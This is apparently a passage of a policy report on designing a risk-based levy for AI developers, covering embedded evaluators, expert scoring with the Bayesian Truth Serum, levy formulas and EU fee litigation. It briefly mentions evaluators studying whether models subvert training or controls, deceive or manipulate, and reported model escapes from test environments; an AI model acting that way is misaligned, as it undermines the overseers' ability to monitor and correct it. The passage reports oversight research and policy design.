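The case for embedded evaluators is that risk can arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An outsider who receives only the model to test can't examine those procedures.

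Anthropic and OpenAI had both started embedding outside evaluators by mid-November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators with narrower tasks.

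| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

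These projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The evaluators also have less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

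Staff may hesitate to speak even when the rules allow it. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, a public supervisor would need legal protection for employees who talk to its examiners.

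Evaluators also have to negotiate what they can publish. Reuters reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic now says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

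Those terms may work for research, but they would not be acceptable for a levy, because a developer could withhold confirmation of the facts that would raise its bill. A regulator could counter this by assuming the worst about anything a developer refuses to confirm.

Another difficulty is that raters may have financial ties to the developers they rate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contracting, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. To avoid these conflicts, the regulator could assign an auditor to each developer and use a levy to pay for the audits.

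The present arrangements also make it hard to compare developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove each developer's safety claims. This is a good way to check whether a company is telling the truth, but a developer that makes modest claims could pass while a safer one with bolder claims fails. For a levy, evaluators need to ask every developer the same questions. Of the evaluators named so far, only METR works inside both companies, and a ban on serving two developers at once would make it harder for one team to compare them.

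Better access would make evaluators a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used for public models, and that they later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a rater holding several developers' secrets would need security as good as the developers' own.

### Paying experts to be honest

Trout's indemnity fee depends on a survey of experts, who might answer carelessly or say what suits their employers. The regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout therefore proposes scoring the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a four-step method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

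1. The regulator asks a question with fixed answers, such as how likely a training run of a given size is to cause a particular disaster within ten years.
2. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the other experts will choose each one.
3. The regulator compares the share that chose each answer with the average prediction (a geometric mean).
4. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and if their own predictions were accurate.

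The score for an answer is:

*score = ln(actual share / predicted share)*

| Chance of the disaster | Experts who chose it | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 65% | −0.26 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 20% | +0.41 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 15% | +0.29 |

The middle answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41, because 30 percent of experts chose it and the group had predicted 20 percent. The most popular answer loses points because the group expected even more experts to choose it.

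The second part of the score penalizes inaccurate predictions. An expert who predicts every share exactly loses nothing. In this example, an expert whose predictions matched the group's average would lose 0.05 points, and one who predicted 80, 10 and 10 percent would lose 0.23. If both chose the middle answer and the regulator paid $10,000 a point, the first would earn about $3,600 and the second about $1,700.

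Experts expect to do best by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the experts who believe the middle answer expect 30 percent of the panel to agree, while everyone else expects 17 percent. The average prediction is then about 20 percent. Those who believe the middle answer expect its share to be higher than that, so they expect to do best by giving it. This holds only if they also expect most of the panel to be honest.

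### Letting developers take part

Developers know things about their models that independent experts don't, so Trout wants them on the panel. They could report how dangerous they think a model is without revealing the secrets behind that judgment. But a developer would also want to lower its own fee, and a reward of a few thousand dollars for honest reporting would be a much weaker incentive.

Trout offers two remedies. The regulator could make the payments for honesty far larger, or it could ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee. The answer would then affect only its competitors' fees. If all the developers agreed to understate the risk, they would all pay less, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees.

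This may overcorrect, because a developer could now profit by exaggerating. Suppose everyone else on a panel of 100 puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, which implies a fee of $10 million. If one developer says 1 in 10,000, the average rises by about 9 percent, and each competitor pays roughly $900,000 more. Using the median would remove that effect, but also the influence of a lone expert who had found a real danger.

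Trout would limit developers' influence by making the vast majority of the panel independent experts. But he wrote a year later that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the industry, so such a panel would be hard to fill. The experts would also struggle to tell which of two developers had the safer security system unless auditors had examined both.

### What the scores can't detect

The method scores collusion the same way as private knowledge. Suppose 20 of 100 experts honestly hold the middle view, as the group predicts, and ten others secretly agree to give the same answer. That answer's share rises to 30 percent and everyone who gave it scores 0.41, although nobody has learned anything new. Four developers acting together could raise the share only to 24 percent, for a score of 0.18, but a smaller panel would be easier to manipulate. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward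 whistleblowers.

Experts could also weaken the method without colluding. If they knew how the others would answer, their predictions would be accurate and every answer would score close to zero. Trout would therefore ban participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. But other researchers regularly publish surveys of AI experts, and a yearly fee would reveal much about the previous year's answers. The regulator would have to change the questions often enough to keep predictions uncertain, which would make it harder to compare results from year to year.

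Shared error is a more serious problem, because honest experts can all be wrong. Suppose 90 percent of the panel underestimates a danger and 10 percent judges it correctly, when the group had predicted that the answers would split 85 to 15. The correct experts score ln(0.10/0.15), or −0.41, while the others score slightly above zero. The method has worked as intended, since everyone answered honestly, but the regulator has paid more for the wrong answer and would set the fee too low.

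The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so nothing would correct such an error. Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more tests. A regulator could run some by asking the panel questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how long a new model's safeguards will withstand an expert team, or how many escapes each developer will report in the next year. If the panel did badly, the regulator would have a strong reason not to base a fee on its answers, though doing well would not prove that the panel can judge catastrophes.

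## What might an AI levy formula look like, and where would it break?

The following formula for a risk-based levy on AI developers is only an illustration, and its rates do not come from any estimate of harm. It multiplies a base that auditors can check by two measures of risk:

*levy = AI revenue × tier rate × safeguards factor*

The tier rate depends on how dangerous the developer's most capable model is. The safeguards factor runs from 0.8 for the developer with the strongest safeguards to 1.2 for the one with the weakest, the same range as the FDIC's multiplier for loss severity.

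| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Tier rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Safeguards factor | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| **Yearly levy** | **$32 million** | **$24 million** |
| Levy as a share of revenue | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Developer B pays three times as much per dollar of revenue as Developer A because B's model is more dangerous and its safeguards are weaker. A's total bill is larger only because A has more revenue.

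If the regulator wrongly put A in B's tier, A would owe $64 million. That mistake is easy to make while developers define their own capability levels and testers disagree about what a model can do. Going from the worst safeguards to the best would save A $16 million, or 0.04 percent of revenue, by cutting its bill from $48 million to $32 million. A dispute over its tier therefore involves twice as much money as a complete overhaul of its safeguards would save.

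### How steep the scale must be

Suppose the overhaul costs A $200 million a year. The levy covers that cost only if

*revenue × tier rate × (highest factor − lowest factor) ≥ cost of the safeguards*

For A, the tier rate multiplied by the spread of the factor must be at least 0.5 percent. In the illustrative formula that product is 0.04 percent, so the scale would have to be at least 12.5 times as steep. The regulator could raise the rate, widen the spread of the factor, or do both.

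| Tier rate | Safeguards factor | A's bill, worst to best safeguards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 to 1.2 | $48 million to $32 million | $16 million |
| 0.1% | 0.5 to 5 | $200 million to $20 million | $180 million |
| 1.25% | 0.8 to 1.2 | $600 million to $400 million | $200 million |

A tenfold range sounds extreme, but one insurer of Michigan fuel tanks used it, and premiums there could make it worthwhile to replace old tanks early. A levy should pass the same test, at least for the precautions the regulator most wants. (A developer may have other reasons to invest in safety, such as its reputation, in which case a smaller discount could tip the decision.)

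Widening the factor is better than raising the rate because it lets a developer with good safeguards pay less. At a rate of 1.25 percent, A would owe $400 million even with the best safeguards, and a mistake that doubled its rate would cost it another $400 million.

Firms with lower revenue also save less, although their safeguards may cost just as much. If B, the more dangerous firm, needed the same $200 million programme, the illustrative formula would save it only $8 million a year, giving it half as much incentive to improve as A.

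A levy that rises steeply with risk needs accurate ratings, which don't exist yet for most of what a regulator would want to measure. The regulator could reserve the largest discounts for precautions that an inspector can confirm, such as isolating test environments from the internet, and give only small discounts for scores on disputed tests. The levy would then miss some real differences in risk, but developers would be less likely to spend heavily on measures that do little to reduce it.

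### Cheaper ways to cut the bill

A developer can also lower its bill without becoming safer. Suppose A could raise its safeguards score from worst to best by spending $5 million on training its model to refuse the requests in the regulator's tests. A would gain $11 million a year under the illustrative scale and $175 million under the tenfold one. A steeper scale strengthens the incentives both to improve and to cheat.

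The regulator can write new tests for each rating and keep them secret. It can also recalculate past bills when auditors find that a good score was misleading. If auditors catch one in four such developers, the penalty must be at least four times the saving to remove the expected profit. That would be $64 million under the illustrative scale and $720 million under the tenfold one. A court might be reluctant to uphold such a large penalty unless auditors could prove that the developer had deliberately trained for the test, which would be difficult because such training is hard to distinguish from ordinary safety training.

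Reclassifying revenue may be easier still. If A sold AI as part of its office software and persuaded the regulator to count half of its AI revenue as ordinary software sales, its bill would fall by $16 million, as much as it would save by overhauling its safeguards.

Incident reports create a similar problem. If each reported escape from a test environment raised the factor by 0.1, reporting one would cost A $4 million. If the regulator had a 20 percent chance of discovering an unreported escape, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to make hiding it unprofitable. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be far too low.

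One remedy is to charge nothing extra for an incident that a developer reports within days and fixes, and to raise the factor sharply for one that inspectors find in its logs. The levy would then reflect risk less accurately, since a developer with many prompt reports may be more dangerous. But without honest reports the regulator would have no reliable record. Repeated failures of the same kind could still raise the factor, because they suggest that the developer didn't fix the cause.

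### When payment looks like permission

A developer that has paid a levy on its risk may feel entitled to take that risk. Its executives could tell a court or a worried employee that the government had assessed the danger and charged the company for it.

That argument would have some force only if the charge equalled the expected harm, which is far too uncertain for a $32 million payment to show that A had covered it. The law creating the levy should therefore state that paying is no defence in a lawsuit and does not count as complying with safety rules. Some conduct should also be banned rather than charged for, so that a developer that can't contain a model can't keep running it by accepting a factor of 1.2.

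Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and fines them separately if they break the rules. The fees for 2025 totalled €54.8 million, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined one platform, X, €120 million.

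A regulator can come to depend on the payments too. If an AI regulator kept the levy, moving A up a tier would add $32 million to the regulator's budget, and ordering A to withdraw a model would cut the regulator's income. The EU's fee avoids this because it is based on the Commission's costs. In 2025 the Commission hired staff later than planned and spent €15.7 million less than it had estimated. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. A risk-based levy can't be limited to the regulator's costs, so the money should go to a separate fund or the treasury.

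### New entrants

The levy would barely affect a small company. A start-up with $100 million in revenue, in B's tier and with the worst safeguards, would owe $240,000. The rating could cost much more. If resident examiners cost $12 million per developer, as in the earlier staffing example, a start-up that had to pay for its own would spend 12 percent of its revenue on them, compared with 0.03 percent for A. The regulator should therefore pay for ratings from the pooled levies.

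Deposit insurance offers two further ways to protect smaller firms. In 2010 Congress raised the minimum size of the deposit insurance fund from 1.15 to 1.35 percent of insured deposits, and told the FDIC to offset the increase's effect on banks with less than $10 billion in assets. An AI law could likewise require only large developers to build up a reserve. The FDIC also assigns a default rating of 2, the second-best grade, to the rare large bank that examiners have not yet rated. For an unrated AI developer, a default factor of 1.0 would avoid penalising it for not having been examined yet, while 1.2 would give it a reason to seek an examination.

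Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU caps each platform's supervisory fee at 0.05 percent of its provider's worldwide profit in the previous financial year (Euronews, 2025), so a provider that made a loss should owe nothing. That seems reasonable for a struggling newcomer but not for a huge company that loses money because it is growing fast. The Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules on 31 August 2026 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*), which makes its provider, OpenAI, liable for the fee. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), more than three times the 45 million at which those rules apply. If OpenAI made a loss in the relevant year, the cap would still reduce its fee to zero.

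Revenue is a better base than profit for this reason, but a developer with a dangerous model and no customers would still owe nothing. The regulator could add a minimum charge for each tier, say $5 million in B's tier. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would then owe 5 percent of it, so the minimum should apply only to developers that spend heavily on computing power.

### Moving abroad

A levy of 0.08 percent of revenue is unlikely to make developer A relocate, though one of $400 million might. When the FDIC widened its exposure base in 2011 to include more of banks' borrowing, some of the newly charged borrowing moved to foreign banks' branches.

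The simplest defence is to charge developers on their sales to customers in the country, wherever the developer is headquartered. If a third of A's revenue came from that country, A would have to give up more than $13 billion in sales to escape the levy. The EU's platform fee already applies to foreign companies because it is based on their users in the EU.

A levy on local sales would miss models that a developer trains and uses abroad without selling access, and models that people download free. Charging worldwide revenue would only partly close these gaps, and other governments would probably object. ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has applied to support X's attempt to overturn its €120 million fine, accusing the EU of "regulatory overreach". The US government would have more reason to object to a levy on American developers'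 sales outside Europe. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is therefore best placed to charge for what they do before they sell anything.

### Ratings that fall behind

Friedman calls the gap between the speed of AI development and the speed of regulation the "pacing problem". Developers know more than regulators and have more resources, and a technology may have changed by the time a rule takes effect. He sees this as a reason to make developers share liability for one another, because they can react faster than officials.

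A yearly rating would often be out of date. If A began using a model in B's tier two months after being rated, it would underpay by about $27 million before its next rating. The regulator could instead change the rate from the day the model first ran inside the company. A would declare a provisional tier before that day, and the regulator would later test the model and settle any difference with interest. Without interest, A would gain by always declaring the lower tier.

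### Five payers instead of 95

Having few payers is a bigger problem for a retrospective pool than for a yearly levy. A pool of $15 billion, about the size of the American nuclear one, costs 95 reactors $158 million each. Five AI developers splitting it equally would owe $3 billion each, or 7.5 percent of A's yearly revenue and 30 percent of B's. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would help B, but if the five had combined revenue of $100 billion, each would still owe 15 percent of its own, or $6 billion for A and $1.5 billion for B.

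If one of five developers couldn't pay, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each, an increase of 25 percent, compared with only about 1 percent for the other reactors if the owner of one couldn't pay. A default is quite likely, because the developer that caused the catastrophe may already be bankrupt.

If AI developers could pay in instalments on the same terms as reactor owners, each would owe at most about $470 million a year, but victims would wait years for the last of the money. The government could pay victims immediately and collect from developers later, but taxpayers would bear the loss if developers failed before repaying it.

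Collecting in advance is no quicker. If the illustrative levy raised $150 million a year from five developers, a fund would take 100 years to reach $15 billion, ignoring interest.

### Reasons, when rivals' data are secret

Developers will want to check how their levy was calculated, and European banks have spent years in court over a similar demand. *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) concerned a levy that banks pay into a fund for dealing with failing banks. The Single Resolution Board, which runs the fund, sorts banks into "bins" for various indicators of risk and converts the results into a multiplier. Each bank's charge therefore depends on how it compares with the others, and nobody can recalculate it without the other banks' confidential figures.

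Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, challenged its charge for 2017. A lower court ruled in 2020 that the Board should have given the bank enough information to verify the calculation. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2021. It held that the Board must disclose its method and enough information for a bank to understand, in essence, how its own situation affected its charge relative to other banks'. The Board doesn't have to reveal competitors' secrets. The bank still won, because the Board could have published the limits of the bins without revealing secrets but didn't.

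By that standard, an AI regulator would have to give A its own scores, the cut-offs between tiers, the scale for the safeguards factor and some anonymous information about other developers. This is fairly easy under the illustrative formula, because A's bill does not depend on B's. It would be harder if the regulator divided a fixed sum among developers according to their relative risk, because each developer's bill would then depend on its rivals' ratings. But today's measurements could support, at most, a levy based on relative risk.

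With so few companies, anonymous figures would still reveal whose they were. If two developers shared a tier and the regulator published their average safeguards factor as 1.0, the one with 0.8 would know its rival had 1.2. Such disclosures could help a competitor, or a thief looking for the developer with the weakest security. The regulator could publish only the cut-offs and let judges see the rest in confidence. The Court of Justice noted that EU courts can demand the data behind a disputed calculation and protect its confidentiality.

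The regulator might defend secret tests in the same way, by publishing what it measures and how it converts scores into charges while withholding the questions. The bank case concerned companies' secrets rather than the regulator's own, so it doesn't settle whether this would be lawful.

A regulator that doesn't adequately explain a levy can take years to correct the mistake. According to Lexploria, a legal database, the Single Resolution Board withdrew a March 2020 levy decision and replaced it in December 2022 to correct the reasons it had given, and the replacement was also challenged in court. The Board acknowledges that judges later annulled the 2021 levies of seven French and German banks because it had not properly explained how it set the fund's yearly target. The judges found nothing wrong with the substance. An AI regulator that divides a fixed sum among developers would therefore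 have to justify the total as well as each developer's share.

The fund's limits have also caused trouble. It had eight years to reach 1 percent of insured deposits, and the Board could in principle collect no more than 12.5 percent of the target in any one year. Eight such payments add up to exactly 100 percent, so the fund cannot catch up if the target rises. Suppose the target is $8 billion for four years and then jumps to $12 billion. The fund can collect $4 billion in the first four years and $6 billion in the next four, which leaves it $2 billion short.

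Something similar happened when deposits rose sharply from 2020, and the Board exceeded the limit. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Spielmann* (2026) summarises advice to the court that the levies for 2022 and 2023 were unlawful, partly because the limit applied even in exceptional circumstances. The judges have not yet ruled and may disagree. A law that gives an AI fund both a target and a yearly limit should specify which takes priority when they conflict.

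### Notice and appeal

The EU's platform fee has faced a different legal problem. The Commission divides its costs among the platforms based on their average monthly users in the EU. For the 2023 fee, it estimated those numbers with data from two outside companies and attached its method to each platform's bill. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok argued before the EU's General Court that the Commission should have used the platforms' own reported figures, and that it had no legal basis for adopting its method in an attachment to the bills.

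The judges rejected the first argument. Platforms counted users differently and some claimed confidentiality, so the Commission had good reason to apply one method to all. The court added that only a platform's size relative to the others mattered for the fee. This reasoning is encouraging for an AI regulator, which would also need one set of tests in place of each developer's own.

But TikTok won on the second argument. The court called the method for counting users an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a kind of general rule. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and EU governments can object to it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court annulled the fees for Facebook and Instagram on the same ground that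 day.

An AI levy's tiers, tests and conversion from scores to rates are at least as essential to calculating what a developer owes as a count of users. Under EU law, they would probably have to go through the same procedure. American law differs, but the FDIC took a similar approach in 2011, when it promised not to make discretionary adjustments to large banks' scores until it had published guidelines for comment and its board had adopted them.

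This kind of notice makes ratings slower to change. The Commission told the court that a very detailed method might need updating every year, but the court was not persuaded. An AI regulator could write only the lasting parts into the rule, such as which dangers it tests for and how it turns results into tiers. It could then change individual test questions without a new rule. A new danger that no existing tier covers is harder to handle. The law could allow a temporary charge for it that expires unless the regulator completes the full procedure within, say, a year.

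Each developer also needs notice of its own bill. The Commission sent TikTok a provisional figure on 29 September 2023, TikTok commented on 12 October, and the final decision came on 27 November. Two weeks may be enough to dispute a count of users, but a developer disputing the results of capability tests might have to rerun them, so a month or two seems more realistic.

TikTok won its court case but did not get its money back. The judges left the fee in place for up to 12 months after their ruling becomes final, because refunds could have left the Commission without the money to supervise platforms. That period has not begun, because the Commission has appealed against the ruling. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* records that the Commission also appealed against the Meta ruling in November 2025.

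The rulings did not end the dispute. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reports that the judges left open whether the outside data were fair. By March 2026 eleven cases were pending over the fees for 2023 to 2025, although every company had paid its 2025 fee on time. *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (MLex, 2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon and others object to the use of group-wide profits, among other things. An AI levy on group revenue would stop A from relabelling its sales, but it could draw the same complaint.

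This litigation concerns fees of about €55 million a year, shared among some two dozen services. Tier placement alone could change a single AI developer's levy by $32 million a year, so regulators should expect nearly every contested rating to reach a court. Requiring developers to pay before they dispute a rating would keep the system funded, but it would be fair only if refunds carried interest. If developer A overpaid $32 million and waited three years for a refund, interest at 5 percent would be about $5 million.
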